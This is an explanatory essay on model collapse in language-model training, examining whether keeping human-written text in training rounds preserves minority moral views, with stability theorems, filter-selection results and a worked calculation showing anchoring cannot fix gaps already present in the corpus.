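# Skew in Human-Written Training Data and the Limits of Human Data as a Safeguard for Moral Diversity

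## What human-data anchoring is and the argument against relying on it

Human-data anchoring is the practice of keeping human-written text in each round of a language model's training, so that a model trained partly on other models' output does not drift from what people wrote. It is the usual remedy for model collapse, a loss of variety and rare content that can follow when developers train models repeatedly on model output. Moral views are among the content at risk. Anchoring may help preserve them, since later models can keep learning an unusual conviction if the people who hold it wrote it down and the text stays in the training data. The argument against relying on anchoring is that it can preserve only what the existing text contains, and English-speaking, Western and heavily online writers produced a disproportionate share of that text.

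A model's moral views matter partly because they can influence people's own. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot made participants' moral judgments more lenient or more stringent, and the shifts lasted at least two weeks. The researchers had set up the chatbot to persuade, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary use changes people's moral judgments.

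### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first. Developers gather a corpus of up to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), most of it from the web, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

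where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the prediction draws on, and $\Theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The sum has one term per token. A moral opinion that fills a million pages therefore pulls on the parameters far more often than one that fills ten, whatever the number of people who hold either. The product is a base model, which continues a text in whatever vein it starts: a sermon as a sermon, an atheist's blog post as an atheist's blog post.

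Supervised fine-tuning then makes the base model more like an assistant. The objective stays the same, but the data consists of prompts paired with suitable answers. People wrote the early collections of these pairs, but larger "teacher" models now write many of them.

The last stage, as *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) outlines it, uses preference data. Human annotators rank several candidate answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score answers. Developers then adjust the assistant to maximise

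$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the assistant, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty ties the assistant to the earlier model, and to human text only through that model. Some developers also use a strong model instead of annotators to supply the preferences.

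*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, describes training on human feedback as a "layer of manners" over the base model. This training may also shape the model's answers to moral questions. A base model can continue texts written from many outlooks, and annotators' rankings help settle which outlook becomes the default when the user has specified no culture, religion or viewpoint.

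### Why developers train on model-written text

A self-training loop is repeated training in which each model learns partly from text that earlier models produced. Some of these loops are accidental, because developers train on text scraped from the web, which now contains a great deal of machine output. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine output made up roughly 30% of the internet as of 2025.

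Developers create other loops deliberately, largely because of cost. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes data collection as requiring a lot of computing, money and social effort. Jarvis and colleagues cite a calculation that paying conservative wages for the human labour behind a training corpus would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Human text also lacks some of what developers want, such as worked-out reasoning, and some site owners now block the crawlers that collect it.

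*It's All Training* (2026) shows how far model-written text can replace human text. It presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote, chiefly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of these are articles that Wikipedia's editors list as vital. About a fifth of SYNTH is in languages other than English, mostly a handful of European languages. The human text is source material and is not in the training mix, so SYNTH is at best a loose case of anchoring. A moral tradition absent from the source articles can enter such a corpus only through the models that write it.

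In mathematics and programming, the loop has a built-in check because developers can keep only the proofs that verify and the code that runs. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that subjective writing may have no trusted reference or judge. For example, developers can't run a test to verify an answer about what a son owes his father.

### Model collapse and the standard remedy

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare content, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

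Chance alone can start this process. Burden and colleagues imagine a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and 99% wear blue. In a random sample of 20 people, the probability of finding no red hats is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. A model trained on a sample without red hats would write only about blue ones, its output would dilute the red hats in the next sample, and after enough rounds red hats would disappear. But in a sample of 2,000 people, the probability of missing every red hat falls to about one in 500 million.

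Shumailov and colleagues noted early in this literature that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups. In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, the AI researcher Leqi Liu extends the point from content to style, saying that people from minority groups may express things differently and that such text will appear less and less.

To test the process on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, over several generations, each on text that the previous generation had produced from a set of Wikipedia articles. The model got worse at predicting real text over the generations when they kept none of the original articles, but only slightly worse when they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round. The second run also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text is not the only difference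 between the runs.

Their account of the training data gives a compact definition of anchoring. In simplified notation, the data for the next round is a mixture,

$$D_{\text{next}} = w_1 D_{\text{model}} + w_2 D_{\text{previous}} + w_3 D_{\text{human}}$$

in which $D_{\text{model}}$ is the newest model's output, $D_{\text{previous}}$ is the previous round's data, $D_{\text{human}}$ is the original human data, and the three weights sum to one. Anchoring means keeping $w_3$ above zero. A "replace" design, which discards old data each round, sets it to zero. An "accumulate" design keeps all earlier data, so $w_3$ shrinks as model output piles up but the human text never leaves, and *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises later work as finding that accumulation avoids collapse.

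Van Duijn and colleagues call anchoring in real human data "the standard mitigation". Burden and colleagues want the law to support it by granting rights of access to data from before 2022, when generative models became widely available.

### Moral views and three kinds of minority

A moral view here means a position on what people ought to do, what they may do, or whose interests count, together with the reasons its holders give. Researchers sometimes use a coarser description. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, represents a person's outlook as six weights, one for each "moral foundation" (such as care, authority or purity) in a psychological questionnaire. The weights show what a person emphasises, but two people with identical weights can still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat beef.

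The corpus share of a view is the proportion of relevant human-written training text that expresses it, and its population share is the proportion of people in a stated population who hold it. Text can mention a view without expressing it. For example, a hostile article about a religious duty adds to the text on the subject but contains little of the case believers would make for that duty.

A minority position is a view that is rare in a stated distribution. The distribution has to be stated because how rare a view is among people can differ from how rare it is in text. The placement of the three examples below is a plausible guess, not a measurement.

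Some views are rare both among people and in human writing. The Koyukon of interior Alaska, a people of a few thousand, traditionally hold that a hunter owes respect to the animal he has killed and must treat its remains accordingly. Much of the writing about this view is by outside ethnographers.

Other widely held views are rare in text. Hundreds of millions of Hindus regard rites for dead ancestors, called *shraddha*, as a duty. They learn this duty at home and from priests, largely in Indian languages, and seldom need to defend it on an English-language forum.

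A view that few people hold can also be common in text. Effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do the most good they can with their money and careers, has few members compared with the major religions, but they write a great deal, mostly in English and on the open web.

Anchoring treats these cases differently, and a little algebra shows how. Let $P$ be a view's population share, $C$ its corpus share, and $M$ its share of the relevant output of a model after repeated training. Then

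$$P - M = (P - C) + (C - M)$$

The first bracket is the coverage gap, or what the human data lacked from the start. The second is the retention loss, or what repeated training removed. Suppose 10% of people recognise a duty, 0.5% of the relevant text expresses it, and 0.3% of the model's output does. The coverage gap is then 9.5 percentage points and the retention loss is 0.2 points. Flawless anchoring would recover only the 0.2 points. For effective altruism, the coverage gap is probably negative, meaning the view is more common in the text than among people, and flawless anchoring would preserve that surplus.

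### The argument

The case against relying on anchoring runs as follows.

1. Anchoring holds a model near its human data.
2. That data is skewed: it over-represents the moral views of English-speaking, Western and online writers relative to the world's population.
3. The skew shapes the moral views that the model expresses.
4. Therefore anchoring cannot protect moral views that the human data barely contains.

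Premise 1 is a concession that anchoring works. If anything, it overstates how well anchoring works, because *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* cites a finding that a model's output is less diverse than its training data even before any loop begins. Premise 2 is a factual claim about who writes and what crawlers collect.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to doubt. A model can learn a view from a small part of its corpus and state it well when a user asks. Fine-tuning and preference data can also shift the model's default answer away from the one the corpus alone would produce. The argument holds only if, despite these effects, the model's answers still roughly reflect the proportions of views in the text.

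Jarvis and colleagues come close to the same conclusion by a different route. They argue that collapse will hit low-resource communities first and hardest, but they also consider the possibility that, with enough real data, output may settle at content "no more biased than it otherwise would be in the first generation". That would ease worries about collapse but not about *shraddha*, because that problem is already present in the first generation.

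### The opposing claim

The opposing claim is that human data does protect minority views, for two reasons. First, retained human text preserves rare views because every new model learns from the original words, so repeated copying cannot erase them. Second, a model needs only a fixed amount of text to learn a view, regardless of how many people hold it.

The size of training corpora supports this reply. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) puts the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens. A view that made up one millionth of that corpus would still have 15 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred long novels. Similarly, the red hats, at a 1% share, are likely to be missing from a sample of 20 but almost certain to appear in a sample of 2,000. According to this reply, a coverage gap of 9.5 points is not a concern, because a model doesn't have to express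 each creed in proportion to its number of followers.

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) provides some further support for this from models that judge scientific papers. Training on AI-written reviews made the models' judgments more alike. But after further training on official reviews only, models whose predecessors had learned from AI-written reviews were not consistently more uniform than the rest. Fresh human judgments seem to have reversed most of the effect, although the earlier exposure left the models more prone to uniformity when AI-written reviews were reintroduced.

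The opposing claim is mostly an inference from results about the stability of training, and few if any researchers defend it in full. Shumailov and colleagues come nearest when they write that where the tails of a distribution matter, "one needs access to real human-produced data", but they do not say it is enough. Gizmodo's article on the same study presents a warning from the computer scientist Emily Wenger that minority viewpoints could be "potentially erased", alongside the researchers' advice to preserve access to the original data. A reader could easily take that advice as a complete answer to the warning.

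Schaeffer and colleagues, who think fears of collapse are overblown, do not go that far either. The stability results they rely on concern average error over all the data. The researchers still expect some rare real data to be lost under realistic conditions, often to the detriment of subgroups. *Technohybridism* (2026) observes that the collapse literature studies a closed technical loop and judges it by model quality. Applying those findings to the survival of moral views requires a further argument. The claim that a model needs enough text expressing a view, rather than a proportionate amount, is a separate hypothesis about learning that no stability result establishes.

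Whether human data protects moral diversity also depends on whether protection means that a model can explain a view when asked or that it includes the view by default. The corpus may well contain enough good text for a model to explain why Hindus perform *shraddha*. But if a user asks what the living owe the dead without naming a religion, the model's answer could still leave out the duty to perform it.

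## What the stability results guarantee

The first premise, that anchoring keeps a model close to its human data, rests on a small group of theorems and on experiments with fairly small models. Many of the theorems are about one procedure, in which a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to the new data, and repeats this for many rounds.

### Replace: the spread shrinks to zero

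A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has two parameters. The mean $\mu$ is its centre and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures its spread. If people's views on a moral question lie along a line from strict to lenient, with most near the middle, the variance measures how much they disagree.

Under a replace design, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the current $n$ data points.
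2. Draw $n$ new points from a bell curve with that mean and variance.
3. Discard the old points and return to step 1 with the new ones.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that if $n$ stays fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability one. This is surprising at first, because no single round favours shrinkage. On average, the new variance equals the old one. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the change in round $k$ as

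$$\sigma^2_{k+1} = \sigma^2_k \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

where the fraction is a random multiplier whose average is exactly 1. The variance shrinks because the multipliers compound. A variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends at 99% of where it began. Over many rounds the typical run therefore dwindles, while a few runs swell enough to keep the average across all runs constant.

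Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds the decline takes grows roughly in proportion to $n$. With 100 points per round, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds and to about 0.004% after 1,000.

A developer could discard all the human data and still avoid this outcome, but only by generating more text each round. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) analyze a simple case where only the mean is unknown. Each round adds an error of one divided by that round's sample size. If the sample doubles every round, the later rounds together add no more error than the first fit to human data did. If the sample stays the same size, the error grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the matching result for variance, which persists when each round's data replaces the last only if the dataset grows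 faster than linearly.

### Accumulate: the spread settles

An accumulate design changes only step 3: the researcher keeps the old points and adds the new ones to the pile. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that for a one-dimensional bell curve the expected variance then converges to

$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance and $n$ is the number of points added per round. The fraction is always positive for $n$ above 1. It is about 84% for 10 points per round, 98% for 100 and 99.8% for 1,000.

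The variance settles because each round matters less than the one before. By round $k$ the newest points make up only $1/k$ of the pile, and the damage that their sampling error does to the variance is proportional to $1/k^2$. The formula is in fact equal to the infinite product

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

in which each factor is roughly the shrinkage from one round. The factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never reaches zero.

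The theorem concerns the expected variance, which is weaker evidence than it looks, because under replace the expected variance also holds steady while nearly every actual run collapses. The simulations by Kazdan and colleagues provide evidence about actual runs. Over 100 rounds, with between 10 and 1,000 points per round, the fitted variance levelled off quickly under accumulate.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates both results and adds a formula for the Wasserstein distance between the first and final curves. This distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Under accumulate, the expected squared distance settles at $2(1-\sqrt{\alpha_n})$ times the original variance, where $\alpha_n$ is the fraction in Kazdan and colleagues' formula. For 100 points per round,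 this is about 1.6% of the original variance. The guarantee holds only if nobody filters the new points with a biased standard.

### Where the positive results come from

The accumulate result goes back to Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Their theorem is about linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first model learns from $T$ real examples that contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each later model learns from its predecessors' predictions, with fresh noise added. After $m$ rounds the expected error under the two designs is

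$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, m \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

The first expression grows without limit. The sum in the second never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so however long the loop runs, the error is at most 64% above that of a model trained only on the real examples.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that every round reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of examples, and that the new examples are a fair sample of what the model predicts. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result to exponential families, a broad class of standard statistical models. Neither result covers a neural network trained on text.

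The evidence for that is experimental. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then on stories that the models had written. Models trained under replace got steadily worse at predicting held-out stories, while those trained under accumulate stayed as good or improved. Because the accumulate models also had more data, the researchers ran a control in which they discarded the old stories but generated enough new ones to match the larger dataset. Those models still deteriorated, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone does not explain the benefit of keeping the original stories.

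Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, of 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of assistant answers. They also tested a design closer to what developers can afford, in which the pool of data keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Error under this design was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace, and it typically levelled off.

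Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, had already proved a result for a different kind of anchor. In their design every round uses the same real dataset, plus output from the latest model only. For every real example there are $\lambda$ synthetic ones. The loop is stable if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

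Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, $L$ describes how smooth the training objective is near that model, and $\alpha$ describes how sharply peaked it is there. The bracket is never below 1, so $\lambda$ must be under one half, which means real data must make up more than two thirds of each round's mix. Under this condition, a model that starts close enough to the best model converges to it, or stays near it when samples are finite.

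This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments with image generators, one model stayed stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic images, while another, trained on photographs of faces, needed $\lambda$ below one half. The theorem also assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that, as far as they know, no developer has built a frontier model this way.

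### What the guarantees measure closeness to

All of these papers measure success against the original data. Kazdan and colleagues compare the final mean and variance with the originals. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measure error against the relationship that generated the first batch of examples. Bertrand and colleagues define their target as the model that best fits the distribution of the real data. None of the formulas contains a term for what any group of people believes.

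These researchers treat the original data as a sample from a "true" distribution. Developers drew their text from what crawlers could reach, so the true distribution here is that of reachable text. It would be the distribution of moral views among people only if developers had drawn their text from people at random. If a view has a 2% share of reachable text, a perfectly stable loop keeps it near 2%, whether its adherents are 1% of humanity or 20%.

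TinyStories also shows this, though unintentionally. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "real" data in the best-known language experiment on accumulation was itself model output. The loop still stayed close to that data. Accumulation preserves whatever data the loop starts with, regardless of who or what wrote it.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) states that when all synthetic samples derive from one fixed batch of real data, they can never contain more information than that batch. The paper compares this with bootstrapping, a statistical technique that draws repeated samples from a dataset to estimate uncertainty but can't add facts to it. New information has to come from outside the training loop, such as from new human data or from a person or better model that checks the synthetic data, as *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*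 proposes.

He and colleagues study the second option, in which each round combines newly collected real data with output from the previous model. They find that simply pooling the two is always suboptimal. When the amounts are equal, the best weight on the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. But their proof assumes that each new batch comes from the same distribution as the first. New text from the same websites would reduce random error in the model's estimate of what those websites contain, but would not correct a skew in who writes for them.

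Keeping a model close to the original data is harder than preventing collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding enough real data in every round prevents a total loss of variety. But its bound guarantees that the whole distribution stays close to the original only if there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data. In the paper's simulations, adding more synthetic data left the amount of variety roughly constant while the distribution drifted further from the original. A model could thus remain varied while the proportions of the views it expresses change.

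### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether a loop "avoids collapse" depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Several rely on "population risk", the expected error over the whole distribution of real data. The "population" here is data, not people, so the table uses "average error" instead. Its right-hand column applies each definition to a rare moral view, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not do.

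| Collapse means that... | Would this measure register the loss of a rare moral view? |
|---|---|
| average error rises catastrophically | Almost never |
| average error rises at all | Only if improvement elsewhere does not offset it |
| average error grows without limit | Rarely, because the view's small share limits its effect |
| variance shrinks toward zero | Not reliably, since overall variety can survive the loss of one view |
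| error falls at a different rate as data increases | At most indirectly |
| distinct clusters in the data vanish or merge | Yes, if the view forms a cluster of its own |
| rare content disappears | Yes |
| the model produces content with no counterpart in the real data | No, though it could catch an invented version of the view |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

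Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare content, but their Gaussian theorem shows the distance from the original data growing without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into its parts and found that the unlimited growth comes entirely from the mean, which moves further from its starting point each round. The shrinking variance contributes only a bounded amount. The theorem is correct, but the growth it proves does not measure the loss of rare content.

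Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophe is avoidable mainly because the most alarming results assume a replace design, which discards the old data after each round of training. In practice, developers keep the older human text and add synthetic text to it. They also use more data with each generation and filter it better. The researchers calculate that in the simplest replace model, where the data is a list of distinct items and each round draws a new list from the previous one, the expected number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. By this estimate, with something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

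That estimate is about the last remaining item. Rare items disappear much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues expect whole clusters of real data to disappear with them, but say it is unclear how many will and how quickly. They also write that, to their knowledge, researchers had not yet connected the definitions that don't depend on average error to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. The theorem on variance by Kazdan and colleagues partly makes that connection, but there was no comparable guarantee against the disappearance of rare content, the definition that matters most for minority positions.

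### How average error can hide the loss of a rare view

Average error weights each kind of content by its share of the data. Suppose a view makes up 0.1% of a corpus. At first the model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, is 2.00 per token on everything else and 3.00 on text expressing the view. After several rounds the loss on everything else has improved slightly to 1.99, while the loss on the rare view has doubled to 6.00. The averages are

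$$0.999 \times 2.00 + 0.001 \times 3.00 = 2.001$$

$$0.999 \times 1.99 + 0.001 \times 6.00 = 1.994$$

The overall score has improved, but the loss on text that adherents of the view would write has risen from 3 to 6. This means the probability the model gives each correct token in that text has fallen by a factor of twenty, from about 5% to about 0.25%.

Something like this happened when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a face generator on photographs of celebrities and added its output to the training data each round. Error rose much more slowly than when new output replaced the earlier data, and the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender. But the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, although every round's data still included the original photographs of people wearing them. This is a visual impression of one model's output, and it concerns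 faces rather than moral views, but it shows that keeping rare examples in the data doesn't ensure that they appear in the output.

Averages over many runs can mislead too. Xu and colleagues considered a replace loop with a known mean and proved that the expected squared error of the fitted variance grows without bound, even though the variance itself almost certainly vanishes. The error is bounded in a run where the variance vanishes, so the growth must come from the few runs in which the variance becomes very large. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical run.

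The count of examples matters as well as their share. For a list of distinct words under replace, Suresh and colleagues proved that the probability that a word survives $k$ rounds is at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the number of times the word occurs in the original data. A word with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. For a word with 10 occurrences, the guaranteed probability is only about 10%. This partly supports the claim that a minority view needs enough text and not a proportionate amount.

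However, the proportion of human data still matters even when there is plenty of it. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many combinations of real and synthetic examples and found that the number of real examples and their proportion each had a significant effect on test error, with the number explaining more of the variation. When they had more than about 1,000 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always increased the error. These were again average errors, so the experiment doesn't show how far a rare view can be diluted before the model loses it.

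### A worked example

A small calculation shows what anchoring can and can't fix. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real view or model.

Suppose that 20% of people hold a view (its population share, $r$) and that 2% of the relevant human text expresses it (its corpus share, $q$). Let $p$ be its share of the latest model's output. Developers build the next training mix from two sources. A fraction $a$ is human text, in which the view has share $q$. The rest is model-written text, in which the view has share $kp$. The factor $k$ covers everything that happens between what a model could write and the text that enters the next mix. For example, developers often sample a model's likelier answers, which would push $k$ below 1 for an unusual view. If the next model reproduces the proportions in its mix, then

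$$p_{\text{next}} = a\,q + (1-a)\,k\,p$$

Take $k = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, and start with a model that matches the corpus at 2%. The next model's share is $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2\% = 1.8\%$. After another round it is 1.72%, and then 1.69%. The decline slows because the human text puts back the same amount every time, while the loss shrinks along with the view's share. It stops where $p_{\text{next}}$ equals $p$:

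$$p^* = \frac{a\,q}{1-(1-a)\,k}$$

provided that $(1-a)k$ is below 1. The table gives this resting point for several human fractions and splits the distance from the population share into the coverage gap, $r - q$, and the retention loss, $q - p^*$.

| Human fraction $a$ | Final share $p^*$ | Coverage gap (points) | Retention loss (points) | Total shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human text only) | 2.00% | 18 | 0 | 18 |
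| 0.5 | 1.67% | 18 | 0.33 | 18.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.71% | 18 | 1.29 | 19.29 |
| 0 (no anchor) | 0% | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Without anchoring, the view disappears, and raising the human fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the view's final share. But going from no anchoring to complete anchoring reduces the 20-point shortfall by only 2 points, because the other 18 were missing before the loop began.

This doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. Rearranging the formula gives

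$$q - p^* = \frac{q\,(1-a)(1-k)}{1-(1-a)\,k}$$

When $k$ is 1 or less, the right-hand side is never negative, so no human fraction can raise $p^*$ above $q$. The population share $r$ doesn't appear in the formula for $p^*$, so if twice as many people held the view but the total amount they wrote stayed the same, the model's output would not change.

The view can rise above its corpus share only if $k$ is greater than 1, meaning that the model-written text entering the mix contains more of the view than the model's output did. This requires someone or something to select in favour of the view. With $k = 1.2$ and $a = 0.5$, the final share is 2.5%. Raising the human fraction to 0.8 lowers the final share to about 2.1%, because anchoring pulls the share back toward its corpus level, which limits deliberate corrections as well as accidental losses. To reach 20% with half the mix still human,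 $k$ would have to be 1.9, so selection would have to nearly double the view's presence in the model-written text every round.

### What the example leaves out

The human fraction stays constant in the example, but in an accumulate design it falls as model-written text is added. With $k$ held at 0.8 and equal batches, the view's share of the accumulated data would drop from 2% to about 1.3% after 10 rounds and 0.85% after 100, and would keep falling toward zero. This doesn't contradict the accumulate theorems, because they assume fair sampling, where $k$ averages 1. Accumulation therefore protects a view against random error but not against a small, steady bias.

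The equation also leaves out chance, which matters most for very rare views. Suppose only five documents express a view and each round includes a random 10% of the human data, as in one of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments. The probability that a given round includes none of the five is $0.9^5$, or 59%. The view can return in a later round if developers draw a new sample each time, but it will probably be lost permanently if they reuse the first sample. Under replace, a view that is missing from one round never returns, because there is no human text to restore it.

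The analysis makes other simplifications. A single $k$ is unlikely to fit every view, since unusual views probably shrink faster than common ones. A view's share of output doesn't show whether the model states the view well or only repeats a caricature of it. The equation assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its training mix, a strict version of premise 3 that may be false. Measuring the shortfall from $r$ assumes that population share is the right target, which is open to dispute. Finally, the equation holds $q$ constant, but people who read and write with the help of models may put less of the view into new human text, which would lower the level that the anchor maintains.

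## Repeated training when the filter or the human data leans one way

The reassuring results on accumulation assume that each new batch is a fair sample of what the model writes. Developers seldom train on such a sample, because they generate more text than they need and keep what scores best on some measure of quality. Users also select when they share only the answers they like. Selection can help repeated training, because a reliable filter removes errors before the next model trains on them. But if the filter's standard leans toward certain views, it leans the same way in every round.

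### Selection toward a target

Qiao and colleagues studied this problem with hospitals and banks in mind. Privacy rules stop these institutions from pooling their records, so each has only a small, unrepresentative set. Each institution then generates synthetic records to make up the shortage and keeps those that most resemble its real ones. A hospital with few young patients, for example, could reject realistic records of children as errors.

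Their mathematical model is the accumulate loop for a bell curve, with a filter added:

1. Fit a bell curve to everything in the pool.
2. Generate candidates from that curve.
3. Keep only the fraction $\alpha$ of candidates nearest to a target, $u^*$.
4. Add these to the pool and discard nothing that is already there.

The data can have several dimensions, so the mean $\bar\mu_t$ after $t$ rounds is a point, and a covariance matrix $\bar\Sigma_t$ takes the place of the variance. The first theorem states that, with probability one,

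$$\bar\mu_t \to u^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\Sigma_t \to 0$$

The mean moves all the way to the target and the variance disappears, even though the original data stays in the pool. With fair sampling and 100 points per round, the same design would keep about 98% of the variance on average.

The second theorem gives the speed. The total variance across all dimensions, written $\mathrm{Tr}(\bar\Sigma_t)$, shrinks at least as fast as a power law:

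$$\mathrm{Tr}(\bar\Sigma_t) = O(t^{-\psi}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

where $\psi$ is larger the more the filter narrows each batch. A power law falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Accumulation no longer protects the variance under selection because the loss per round shrinks too slowly. With fair sampling, the fraction of the variance lost in round $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the total loss is limited. With selection, the fraction lost is at least $\psi/k$, and because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, the variance shrinks toward zero. Generating more data per round doesn't help either. In simulations with a filter that kept the nearest 5% of candidates, the variance followed nearly the same path whether each round added 100, 300 or 500 points.

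A filter can reduce diversity without favouring an unusual view. Suppose the data has one dimension and the target is the human average. Then $\psi$ is one minus the ratio of the kept points' variance to the model's current variance. A filter that discards only the most unusual 10% of candidates has a $\psi$ of about 0.38 and leaves roughly 20% of the original variance after 100 rounds. A filter that discards the most unusual half leaves about 2%. So a quality filter that only selects for typical answers could remove both the strictest and the most lenient moral views.

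The theorems assume bell curves, a scoring rule with a single peak near the target, and a loop that starts close to the target and stays there. If the loop starts far from the target, the kept points lie far from the current mean, and the variance can grow before it shrinks. Moral views are also more likely to form clusters than a single bell curve.

Qiao and colleagues also simulated data with other shapes, including data with several clusters and data with many extreme values. After 200 rounds of accumulation without a filter, the spread was within about 6% of its original value. With a filter, it was below 15% of that value in every case. In data with one small cluster, the smallest cluster in the fitted model still held 16% to 17% of the weight with the filter, compared with 21% to 28% without it. The filter therefore removed most of the spread but reduced the smallest cluster's weight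 by only about a fifth to two fifths.

The researchers also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and dogs. When the filter used only airplanes as its reference, the other classes declined rapidly. In another test, the researchers divided the reference photographs unevenly among ten parties, and two of three standard filters led to images further from the real ones than random selection did. Real photographs were used to train the first generator and as the filter's reference, but not to train later generators. The experiments therefore show the effect of a biased filter without real photographs in the training pool to counteract it.

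Qiao and colleagues propose a remedy in which the parties build a shared reference without exchanging their records. This gave better images than random selection, but Qiao and colleagues warn that if most of the participants share a bias, the shared reference could impose it on everyone. A filter for moral text would carry the same risk if its standard came from many institutions in a few similar countries.

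### When human data keeps a fixed share

Under accumulation, human data makes up a shrinking share of the pool, falling below 1% after 100 rounds of equal batches. A developer could instead keep human data at a fixed fraction $a$ of each round's training mix. Qiao and colleagues do not analyse this case, but a short calculation shows what would change.

Let the human data have mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let the selected model output have mean $m$ and variance $v$. In one dimension, the variance of the mix is

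$$a\,\sigma_0^2 + (1-a)\,v + a(1-a)(\mu_0 - m)^2$$

None of the three terms can be negative, so the variance never falls below $a\,\sigma_0^2$. The mean also can't reach the target. Even if the filter is so strict that every selected output sits exactly on the target, the mean settles 90% of the way there when 10% of the mix is human data. A fixed share of human data therefore prevents total collapse, but if the share is small, the mean can still move most of the way to the target.

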